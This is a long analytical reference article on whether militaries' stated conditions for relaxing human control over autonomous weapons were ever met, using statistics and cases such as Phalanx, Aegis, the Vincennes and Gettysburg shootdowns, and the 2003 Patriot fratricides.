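# Whether stated conditions for relaxing human control over autonomous systems were ever met

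## What it means to relax human control, and how to test a stated condition

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) roughly defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once someone activates it, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Weapons that arguably fit this definition existed before the current excitement about artificial intelligence (AI). The Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars by itself from the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

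To relax human control over a weapon is to let it take a step that used to need a person's decision. Governments and armed forces usually attach a condition when they announce such a change. They may allow the machine more freedom once it has passed a test, a committee has approved it, or a legal question has been settled, or when an attack comes too fast for people to respond. Examples range from the conditions set for ship guns in the 1980s to those AI companies have stated, as of 2026, for supervising their models less closely.

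Suppose an official says that a drone may fire by itself "when it is reliable enough". Testing that condition requires knowing what counts as a failure, how many failures are too many, in what weather and against what enemy the drone must be reliable, and who counts the failures. Official statements tend to leave these details out. When the Department of Defense announced its current policy, it included the requirement that a weapon has "demonstrated appropriate performance, capability, reliability, effectiveness, and suitability under realistic conditions". That wording includes no figure, so a supporter and an opponent of the same weapon could read the same test report and disagree about whether the weapon had passed.

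### Where a person can stand in an attack

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides an attack on a target that nobody planned for into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Sensors find a possible target. Staff then fix it, by confirming what it is and exactly where it is, and keep track of it. Under "target" they choose a weapon, check the rules of engagement, the no-strike list and the likely harm to civilians, and obtain approval. Under "engage" they confirm that the target is hostile and send the order to the weapon's operator. Afterwards they assess what the attack did.

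A shorter list of steps is enough for discussing autonomy: detect, identify, select, fire and, if something looks wrong, stop. Stopping is not one of the Air Force's six steps, but it is the main job of a person supervising an automatic weapon. The Air Force also warns that "target" can be the slowest step because it has so many requirements to satisfy. Anyone who wants a faster attack will therefore look hardest at that step, which is also where people do most of their checking.

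Officials and scholars now usually describe a person's place in a control system with one of three terms that use the word "loop". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces the idea to a 1965 study for NASA, which sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without.

With a human in the loop, the machine attacks only targets that a person has selected. An operator flew earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600, a small flying munition, and chose the target, which the munition could then pursue even after losing its radio link. With a human on the loop, the machine selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as working this way. With a human out of the loop, the machine selects and attacks targets and no one can intervene, as with the Harpy.

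The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these terms to the Pentagon's categories, but the two correspond only loosely. The Pentagon's term "autonomous weapon" covers both supervised and unsupervised machines, so the term alone does not indicate whether a person is watching the machine.

The line between "in the loop" and "on the loop" is also blurry. In DiNapoli's example, a driver who sets adaptive cruise control, steers the car and switches the system off is in the loop if the loop means driving the car, but on the loop if it means only keeping a distance from the car in front. *Principles into Practice* gives a similar example, the AMRAAM, a radar-guided air-to-air missile. The pilot decides that a radar track is hostile and releases the missile, which then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar and picks up the track. The pilot is in the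 loop here because the pilot selected the target.

Weapons with an off switch are harder to classify. Reitinger, in *Warfare*, considers a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in an area but that a commander can turn off, and treats the difference between supervised and unsupervised weapons as one of degree. The sensible test is whether anyone can reach the switch in time. Under the Pentagon's definition, operators of a supervised weapon must be able to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

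Relaxing human control does not require a new machine. Altius can find, track and attack targets by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision to attack, which puts a person in the loop. A change of procedure could quickly move that person onto the loop. A commander can also loosen control while keeping a person in the loop, by allowing a wider search area, a broader class of targets, or less time for each approval. DiNapoli's main complaint about the loop is that it sets no threshold for how much a person must do, so someone who presses "approve" without looking at the screen is still in the loop.

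### Kinds of condition, and the evidence for each

A performance condition sets a standard for how well the machine must work, such as fewer than a given number of wrong attacks per thousand, or no more mistakes than a trained crew makes. The evidence comes from trials or records of use, which are of little use until someone defines failure. A weapon can attack the wrong target or fail to attack the right one, and making it less likely to fire reduces the first error but increases the second. The Department of Defense accepts this trade-off in its directive, which defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission. If the benchmark is a human crew, someone has to test a crew in the same trials.

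A procedural condition requires a review, a test or a signature before control is relaxed. Some American autonomous weapons, for instance, need approval from senior Pentagon officials before development and again before fielding. The evidence is a dated document, so procedural conditions are the easiest to check. They are also the easiest to satisfy in form only, because a signature proves only that someone signed. Outsiders may be unable to confirm even that. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon. In such cases, whether the condition was met is unknown.

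Situational conditions depend on circumstances, usually an attack too fast or too large for people to handle target by target. The main evidence is how long the crew had between detection and impact, how long a person needs to decide, and how many missiles were in the air at once. The crew has to judge this on the spot, so outsiders can only check it later, from recordings. Once the missiles stop coming, the condition no longer holds, so a test can also check whether anyone switched off automatic fire.

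Some stated conditions are promises to settle legal or ethical questions before relaxing control. A court ruling, a treaty or a written legal review can meet a legal condition, but ethical conditions are harder to meet. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks seen from the air twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. This raises the questions of whether the drones may now hunt the tanks one by one and, if that breaks the laws of war, whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. Testing cannot settle these questions. Someone with authority has to answer them and defend the answers, and others may still disagree.

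### What a run of clean trials proves

Suppose the official does name a number, and the testers run the weapon n times without a failure. The failure rate is still not zero. If the true chance of failure in each trial is p, and the trials are independent (the result of one has no bearing on the next), then the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The next step is to find the p that makes this chance 5%:

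(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. A weapon with a higher failure rate would get through n trials without a failure less than one time in twenty, which is what it means to say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The approximation is good for n above 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming operations with no deaths or even no complications.

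So 300 trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 1%, and 30,000 put it below about 0.01%. If the weapon then makes 10,000 decisions to fire, up to about 100 could be expected to be wrong under the first limit, and about one under the second. A single failure during testing raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7. Few armed forces could afford 30,000 live firings of anything expensive, so tests of that size will tend to be simulated, and their results will describe how the weapon behaves in the simulator.

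Test trials can easily fail to be independent. If the software does the same thing every time it runs a scenario, running ten scenarios thirty times each gives closer to ten independent trials than 300. Ten trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 26%.

The conditions under which a safety record was collected matter even more. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, by Quigley, Revie and Dawson, describes a small case of relaxed supervision, in which a hospital moves low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds without electronic monitoring and then reviews the first 100. If none of them came to harm, the rule of three puts the risk for similar patients below about 3%, but that estimate doesn't cover sicker patients.

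Weapons testing has the same gap. Suppose a weapon passes 297 trials in good weather and three under radio jamming. The three jamming trials are compatible with a 63% failure rate under jamming, even though all 300 together suggest a failure rate below 1%. In war someone will jam the weapon, and an enemy who finds conditions in which it fails will try to create them more often, whereas a hospital's patients don't look for weak points in its procedures.

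A count of zero also depends on how carefully anyone looked for cases. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that reviewers who read that no harm occurred in a drug trial should ask how thorough the detection was, how many patients took part and for how long. For a weapon, the equivalent question is whether anyone went to the wreck to see what the weapon had hit.

### Five questions to ask of a condition

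The following yardstick is this reference's own. No government or military has adopted it.

1. Did someone state the condition beforehand? Otherwise officials can fit the standard to whatever the machine already does. It also pays to find the text. Officials often assure worried audiences that Pentagon policy will always keep a human in the loop, and it has never been the policy, according to Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024).
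2. Is it measurable? Two people with the same evidence should reach the same answer. American diplomats have defended vague wording on the ground that the right amount of human judgment varies with the setting, and it is true that one number would not suit both a ship's gun and a drone over a city. That is an argument for a separate number for each weapon. The Pentagon's directive does give one official the job of overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", without stating any.
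3. Did someone independent check it? The builder wants to sell the weapon and the unit at the front wants to use it. Both may be honest and still count a doubtful case as a success.
4. Could a bad result have stopped the change? The space shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986 because cold weather affected seals called O-rings. Engineers had warned about the seals, and a NASA committee ignored them, as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. The check existed and gave the right answer, but the people who made it could not stop the launch.
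5. Can it restore control later? A test result belongs to one version of the software and one kind of enemy, and both change. Somebody has to keep measuring after the weapon enters service, and there must still be enough trained people to take the decisions back.

If the answer to any of these questions is no, people outside the programme have no grounds for believing that the condition protected them. The weapon may still work well, even if nobody ever checked the condition.

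### Met, waived, redefined or untested

An army might promise to let its drones choose their own targets only after they show fewer than one wrong attack in 1,000 under jamming. By the 3/n rule, that would take about 3,000 jammed trials without a wrong attack. If outside testers ran those trials and the army then changed its orders, it would have met its condition.

Now suppose an enemy offensive begins after 200 trials and the minister signs an exception. The minister has waived the condition without changing the standard, and anyone who reads the exception knows that the drones have not met the standard. In the United States, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior review in this way when the military need is urgent.

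A ministry can also redefine a condition so that its drones pass without having improved. For example, it might decide that hitting a civilian lorry no longer counts as a wrong attack if the army uses the same model. This is harder to spot than a waiver because the records show that the drones passed. An exemption can have a similar effect. In 2023 the Pentagon exempted from senior review supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles, provided they fire only at equipment. Kallenborn, an analyst, told Breaking Defense that this made an armed robot dog easier to develop. Some redefinitions are improvements, because testers do learn that they were measuring the wrong thing, but a redefinition is suspicious if it comes just when a weapon is about to fail.

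The last possibility is that front-line units switch on the automatic mode because their radio links keep dropping, and nobody runs the trials. The condition is then untested. A condition is also untested if nobody ever submitted a weapon for assessment under it.

An army may meet its stated condition but relax control for another reason. The drones might pass all 3,000 trials in the same month that a shortage of operators forces the change anyway. Dated documents can help show whether the condition influenced the decision. If the order to switch on automatic fire is older than the test report, the test was not the reason for it.

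## Ship defence guns and missiles: automatic fire when there is no time

Since the late 1970s, warships have carried guns that can pick their own targets and fire without an order, as a defence against anti-ship missiles. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with missiles that flew low over the water. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air defence systems, traces the American Phalanx gun to the alarm that followed. Phalanx entered service in 1980, and by 2017 its makers had built more than 850 for over twenty countries. The US Navy's larger Aegis system, which directs a ship's long-range missiles, can also fire by itself. For both systems, the condition for automatic fire is an attack too large or too fast for the crew to handle.

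### How the two systems work

Phalanx is a six-barrelled 20 mm gun on a swivelling mount with its own radar. One antenna searches for approaching objects. When an object is about 8 km away, a second, more precise antenna starts tracking it. At about 2 km, the system either opens fire or recommends firing, depending on the mode the crew has chosen. The gun fires up to 75 rounds a second while the radar tracks the outgoing bullets and corrects the aim.

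The computer classifies targets by how they move. It discards anything that is moving away from the ship, could not turn in time to hit it, or is outside a speed range the operator can adjust. It does not use identification friend or foe (IFF), the coded radio exchange military aircraft use to identify themselves. A friendly jet flying straight at the ship could pass all these checks, so the crew has to keep friendly aircraft away from an active gun.

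A person normally controls Phalanx directly. According to Horowitz's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), the operator can switch on the automatic mode when there are more incoming threats than a person can track and engage.

Aegis covers the whole ship. Its radar can track more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). Its computer follows rules written by the crew, which the Navy calls doctrine. Scharre's *Army of None* describes four settings. In manual, people carry out the engagement. In Semi-Auto, the computer does part of the targeting calculation, and a person decides whether to fire. Auto SM automates more of the work, but a person still has to act before a missile launches. Auto-Special is the only setting in which the ship fires at whatever meets the rules unless someone stops it, which puts the crew on the loop. A captain can mix the settings,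 such as Auto-Special for cruise missiles and Auto SM for aircraft, which usually leave more time for a decision.

Only the captain, or the officer on watch if the captain has delegated the power in writing, may activate these rules. Even after the rules are activated, nothing can launch until the officer turns a key that lets current reach the weapons.

### How many seconds a crew has

A missile skimming the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is close. With heights in metres, the distance in kilometres at which a radar can first see it is roughly

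d ≈ 4.1 × (√radar height + √missile height)

For a radar 15 m above the water and a missile at 5 m, the distance is 4.1 × (3.9 + 2.2), or about 25 km. The table shows the time left before impact for missiles flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, and at 850 metres a second, about two and a half times the speed of sound.

| Distance from the ship | What happens | Time left at 300 m/s | Time left at 850 m/s |
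|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km | Missile crosses the radar horizon | 83 s | 29 s |
| 8 km | Phalanx's tracking antenna takes over | 27 s | 9 s |
| 2 km | Phalanx can open fire | 7 s | 2 s |

These are best cases, since waves and weather can delay detection.

People need much of that time. Captain Galluch, who had commanded the destroyer USS *Ramage*, demonstrated this to Scharre in a simulator. In manual mode, a trained crew launched a missile in well under a minute. Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half, and Auto-Special took a few seconds.

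Suppose a crew handles targets one after another, taking 40 seconds for each in manual and 15 in Semi-Auto. Against the slower missiles, the crew could fire at five targets in Semi-Auto but only two in manual, the second almost too late to matter. Against the faster missiles, it could fire at one target in Semi-Auto and none in manual. Real crews would do worse, because the interceptor needs time to fly and the crew in the demonstration already knew the target was hostile.

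Galluch saw a similar limit to manual control. He thought it worked well against one or two missiles, but a watch of ten or twelve people can miss incoming threats when they are also directing fighters and shooting at small boats.

The argument from lack of time is that a late shot is no better than none, and that past some number or speed of missiles a crew will always be late. Both points are hard to dispute, but a crew too slow to order a shot is probably also too slow to supervise the system and stop a wrong one. *Meaning-less Human Control* gives a reported response time of around six seconds, from detection to engagement, for several short-range systems similar to Phalanx, and casts doubt on whether anyone can deliberate and abort an attack in that time.

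Horowitz answers that human judgment comes earlier, when a commander authorises the weapon's use and an operator switches it to automatic. This fairly describes how Aegis works, but it means that people judge the situation and leave the assessment of each target to the machine.

### What the Navy tested and what it left to the captain

The Navy tested Phalanx before buying it, and a poor result delayed the purchase. After a trial aboard USS *King* in 1973, the Navy decided the prototype needed better performance and reliability. A later version passed its trials aboard USS *Bigelow* in 1977, and the Navy approved production in 1978.

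The specifications that the gun exceeded on *Bigelow* covered maintenance, reliability and availability. These measure whether the gun works when the crew needs it, so a gun could meet them all and still fire at the wrong object. The Navy seems never to have published a maximum rate of wrong engagements that either Phalanx or Aegis had to meet before a crew could use automatic fire.

For Aegis, the crew does some of this checking itself. Months before a deployment, a board of officers and senior sailors drafts the rules and the captain approves them. When the ship arrives, the crew disables the weapons with the key and runs the rules against the real traffic around the ship to see whether anything would set off a launch in peacetime. This is a sensible way to test for false alarms under local conditions. But the unit that wants to use the rules also tests them, and ordinary traffic shows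 little about how they would work in a battle.

Nobody outside the ship checks whether the condition holds when the captain activates automatic fire, and no public figure defines how many incoming missiles are too many. The Pentagon also exempts defensive systems of this kind from senior review. The provisions for restoring human control are much stronger. In the demonstration, the officer turned the key back as soon as each missile had launched, and in one run the crew destroyed their own simulated missile in flight.

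### Accidents with and without automatic fire

Leaving automatic fire off is also risky. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two Exocet missiles and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx was on standby because the crew did not expect an attack.

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was then in a gun battle with Iranian boats. The airliner had just left Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The cruiser's crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter, although it was flying its usual route with its transponder on. Nobody answered the ship's radio warnings, and the captain gave the order to fire.

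Scharre calls this human error and thinks more automation might have helped, since Aegis, with well-written rules, should not have fired at such an aircraft. *Machine Failing* (2024) gives more weight to the choices procurement officials and contractors made about the software. *Meaning-less Human Control* suggests that investigators may blame operators because it is more comfortable than examining the machine. These explanations are compatible, because the captain made the decision using information that the ship's systems had gathered and the crew had misread. A person in the loop is a weaker safeguard when that person depends on the machine's display.

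Phalanx has hit friendly ships and aircraft as well. During an exercise in October 1989, the gun on USS *El Paso* hit a target drone, then fired at it again as it fell. The rounds struck the bridge of USS *Iwo Jima* and killed an officer. In a 1983 exercise, the gun on USS *Antrim* hit its target as intended, but wreckage bounced off the water into the ship and killed a civilian instructor.

The clearest wartime case came on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War. An Iraqi battery fired two Silkworm missiles, and the battleship USS *Missouri* released chaff, radar-reflecting material meant to draw missiles away. The Phalanx on the nearby frigate USS *Jarrett*, which was in an automatic target-acquisition mode, locked onto the chaff and fired. Four rounds hit *Missouri*, but nobody was hurt. A British destroyer shot down the missiles.

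The condition for automatic fire arguably held on *Jarrett*, because missiles were coming, but the gun still targeted the wrong object. A shortage of time can justify switching a weapon to automatic, but it isn't evidence that the weapon will target accurately.

In a similar accident in June 1996, the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American A-6 aircraft with its Phalanx while the aircraft was towing a practice target. Investigators attributed the accident to human error, concluding that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was clear. Both crew members ejected safely.

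### The Red Sea and USS Gettysburg

The Houthis, a Yemeni rebel group, tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times between October 2023 and late 2024, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). On 30 January 2024 a cruise missile came within a mile of the destroyer USS *Gravely* before the ship's Phalanx, a gun built to stop missiles at close range, shot it down. At 300 metres a second, the missile would have hit about five seconds later.

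The campaign's best-documented mistake involved Aegis. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at F/A-18 jets that were about to land on the carrier USS *Harry S. Truman*. The first destroyed a jet whose two crew members had just ejected. The second missed another jet, passing one or two plane-lengths behind it. The cruiser's crew had mistaken both jets for Houthi cruise missiles. The War Zone's *F/A-18F Was Downed By Friendly Fire As Jets Were About To Land* reported that the strike group had shot down two Houthi cruise missiles and two attack drones in the preceding hours.

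Navy investigators mostly blamed the captain, calling the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also faulted the crew for relying too heavily on information from the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025).

Much of that technology was failing. Link 16, the network that shares the positions of ships and aircraft, had been down for about three hours that evening. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the IFF equipment had broken down repeatedly during the cruise and that the people on watch did not know it was not working. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land. The ship had been with the strike group for only seven of the previous 45 days, and U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases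 Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of joint training among the causes. The Navy later found that the IFF software problem affected other ships too, and it has spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the shootdown.

Lack of time explains little of this, although someone supervising an automatic gun would have had only a few seconds to intervene. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators found people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, and that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. But according to Air Force Times, the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the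 engagement.

### Decades of safe use

Horowitz defends Phalanx by arguing that crews have used it safely for decades. Some opponents of autonomous weapons have largely agreed. *Meaning-less Human Control* notes that in 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on such weapons, reasoned that Phalanx seems to stay under meaningful human control because it works within tight limits, targets munitions and allows a person to override it. Scharre makes a similar case for Aegis, noting that nearly thirty years had passed since *Vincennes* without another such accident. The *Gettysburg* accident has since ended that record, though nobody died.

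The narrowness of the task is an advantage, because few things other than a missile fly fast and low at a warship in open water. But these weapons have spent much less time in automatic mode than in service. Galluch was comfortable sailing for months with no Aegis rules active, and people normally control Phalanx directly. In 2014 a British minister said that even with Phalanx a person had to authorise the weapon's release, which could mean authorising either each burst or the switch to automatic. Most of the weapons' decades in service are therefore little evidence of how safe automatic fire is, since a gun on standby cannot choose the wrong target.

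No navy appears to have published how many hours its ships spent in automatic mode, or how often the weapons fired in it. If there had been 30 automatic engagements in combat, all without error, the rule of three would still allow an error rate of up to about 10%. Counting *Jarrett*'s burst as one error raises that limit to about 15%. The hours matter too, because each hour in which an active gun does not fire on a friendly helicopter nearby is also a success. If a navy released both figures, the case for automatic ship defence could turn out to be much stronger than it looks now.

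The same problem affects comparisons between automatic fire and human decisions. People aboard both *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg* decided to fire, and the *Vincennes* incident alone killed far more people than all the known Phalanx accidents together. But people make most decisions to fire, so they would probably account for most of the accidents even if automatic fire were more dangerous per shot.

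The crews may also deserve much of the credit. Scharre expected the sailors in the demonstration to sit back once Auto-Special was on, but the officer kept a hand on the key. He contrasts them with the US Army crews who trusted the automation of the Patriot missile in 2003. If he is right, another force with the same equipment but less training could have a much worse record.

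## The Patriot missile in 2003: automatic fire and three deaths

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and short-range missiles, and like the Navy's ship systems it can fire by itself. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The crews had permission to fire at missiles, and in both cases the computer had indicated an incoming missile.

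### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station. Its computer works out each object's height, speed and path, and checks whether the object answers an IFF (friend-or-foe) signal. It then shows the object on the operators' screens as a symbol for a friendly aircraft, a missile or something else.

John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who has worked on air defence systems for more than 35 years, describes the Patriot battery's two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the battery launches nothing until an operator authorises it, so a person is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which puts the person on the loop. Hawley's main complaint about automatic mode is that, once it is on, operators have few points at which they can influence what it attacks.

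Operators do have some tools for checking a target. According to UPI (2003), they can send an IFF query, call up the battalion's data on the object and replay its flight history. They can also destroy an interceptor in flight with a hold-fire command. All of this takes time, and a ballistic missile may leave the crew only seconds.

### How automatic fire became normal

When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, but Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft. Hawley's early studies for the Army supported the view that Patriot's automatic rules were too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning they broke down in unusual or ambiguous situations.

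In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched from semi-automatic to automatic mode because semi-automatic was too slow for Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles. The Army left the war confident in automatic mode, but the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, found strong evidence for only about 9% of the reported intercepts, according to Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

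Patriot did not shoot down any friendly aircraft in 1991, but that is weak evidence about how it would perform under looser control. UPI reports that the batteries were on "weapons hold", the strictest of three settings, which allows a crew to fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. The 1984 guidance seems to have been dropped because the Army had a new kind of target that needed automatic fire, and Patriot already had that mode, not because engineers had fixed the brittleness.

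Patriot batteries had narrow formal permission to fire in Iraq in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, describes their role as defence against ballistic missiles. They could also protect themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal, but they had no assigned role against aircraft.

Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, asked in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all, since no Iraqi aircraft had flown. Officially, they were not shooting at aircraft, but a rule against doing so does not protect an aircraft that the computer has labelled as a missile.

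### What exercises had shown before the war

The Army had repeated warnings that Patriot could endanger friendly aircraft. When friendly jets strayed into missile zones during a 1988 exercise called Green Flag, batteries "fired" on them 50% of the time with IFF and radio jammed, and 6% of the time once IFF was restored. A 1993 test in crowded airspace also produced what the National Research Council later called "unacceptably high levels" of simulated friendly fire. According to Boese, Patriot targeted friendly aircraft again in exercises in March 2000 and April 2002. In one exercise, a battery would have shot down a whole formation of four F-16s, according to CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?*.

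In Green Flag, some batteries failed to recognise aircraft as friendly, which is a different error from the one in Iraq, where batteries classified aircraft as missiles. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports a more relevant warning from a series of operational tests, which had shown that Patriot's automatic logic misclassified objects. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and crews' training never covered the findings. The Army assumed that operators would catch the errors, but no one tested whether they could.

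A 1995 conference paper, which UPI describes, proposed that Patriot crews wait 60 seconds before firing at aircraft. In its simulations, friendly aircraft that strayed from their expected path within range of a Patriot did so for 30 to 79 seconds, while hostile aircraft did so for at least 90. The delay would cut friendly fire by 86% without letting any more hostile aircraft through. However, it requires a person who is willing to hold fire, and it doesn't help against a target that arrives in less than 60 seconds.

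### The Tornado on 23 March

At 2:48 a.m. local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado, the second of a pair, was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado's path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile as it began its descent. The battery's screen showed a missile coming straight at the Patriot crew. An IFF query got no answer, and the crew fired in self-defence. The interceptor hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed both men aboard.

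The British board of inquiry found many contributing causes. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought they should have covered only the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery could reach its battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.

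The computer treated the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a missile, so the IFF query was not an independent check on the computer's classification. A single broken transponder undermined both the classification and the check.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence says they had about one minute, and that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Hawley's 2007 report gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, but the difference matters because a crew with a minute has some chance to question the symbol on the screen.

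According to the British account, a person launched the missile. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent. The British board accepted that the crew had followed the rules, but listed those rules among the causes of the shootdown.

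### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Shortly after the Tornado was lost, a British commander said that the Americans had re-evaluated Patriot's rules of engagement and that he could "categorically assure" his crews they were safe. On 24 March a Patriot battery south of Najaf locked its radar onto an American F-16. AP reported that the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar. Nobody was hurt. The battery's crew had reportedly taken cover from artillery and left Patriot in automatic mode. If so, nobody was at the controls to stop a launch.

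After the Tornado accident, Hawley writes in *Patriot Wars*, units put their launchers on standby, apparently because commanders wanted a "second look" before anything fired. The batteries stayed in automatic mode but could not shoot until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk* after a mission over Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's version. Operators at one battery identified the jet as an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which marked its path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also mistook the jet for a missile and concluded that it was itself the target. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched.

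Hawley gives a different account, in which there was no missile and electromagnetic interference had produced a false track. The tactical director at the battalion's command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptors were PAC-3s, a newer type that uses its own radar to search for its target near the end of its flight. With no ballistic missile to find, they found White's jet.

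These versions may differ less than they seem to. Hawley calls the tactical director's words tantamount to an order to fire, and Central Command may have described them by their effect. On Hawley's account, the second look failed because standby blocked every launch, whatever the target, so lifting it also let Patriot fire at whatever the computer had already selected. According to UPI, Patriot had an "engage hold" command that prevents automatic launches against a particular target. But someone would have had to apply it to the false track before the launchers returned to ready, and the tactical director did not expect the order to ready them to cause a launch.

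The agreement between the batteries was also weak evidence. MIT physicist Theodore Postol suggests in *Preventing "Fratricide"* (MIT Technology Review, 2005) that nearby batteries may have picked up each other's radar signals. If he is right, a single cause could make two batteries report the same false missile. CBS News cites a US Army report that "various Patriot locations throughout the theater" were showing missiles that did not exist.

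White radioed that he had seen two missiles launch, and he was dead six seconds later. An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had not destroyed the interceptors in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair and attributed it to hindsight. Central Command eventually said that no disciplinary action was warranted, although its inquiry had found that soldiers broke standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

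After the second shootdown the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval for each shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get that approval, so in Hawley's view the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq had no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to shoot at.

### What one error in 10,000 would mean

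The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days, and nine enemy ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. It gives the ratio of friendly to enemy objects as 4,000 to 1. (Dividing the two figures gives nearly 4,600.)

Suppose Patriot misclassifies one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile and recognises all nine real missiles. Over 41,000 friendly flights, it would misclassify 4.1 on average. The screens would then show an average of 13.1 "missiles", of which 31% would be friendly aircraft. The table repeats the calculation for other error rates.

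| Friendly flights misclassified | Expected false missiles | Share of all "missiles" that are friendly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 4% |
| 1 in 450,000 | 0.09 | 1% |

The real record shows the same effect. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, so 99.995% of flights avoided this fate. Yet American batteries made only 11 engagements in the war, and two of them, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. An official could honestly quote either percentage. The first describes a pilot's risk on one flight, but an operator judging how far to trust a decision to fire needs the second.

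Reducing the share of wrong targets to 1% would have required an error rate of about one in 450,000. By the rule of three, testers would need about 1.35 million flights without a misclassification to show that rate, more than thirty times the number the coalition flew in the whole campaign.

The result would differ in a war with 500 incoming missiles and only 1,000 friendly flights. An error rate of one in 10,000 would then misidentify an average of 0.1 friendly flights as missiles, and an operator who trusted every missile symbol would almost always be right. The Defense Science Board similarly said that Patriot's largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq. A performance condition for a weapon like this should therefore specify the number of friendly objects expected nearby as well as the acceptable error rate.

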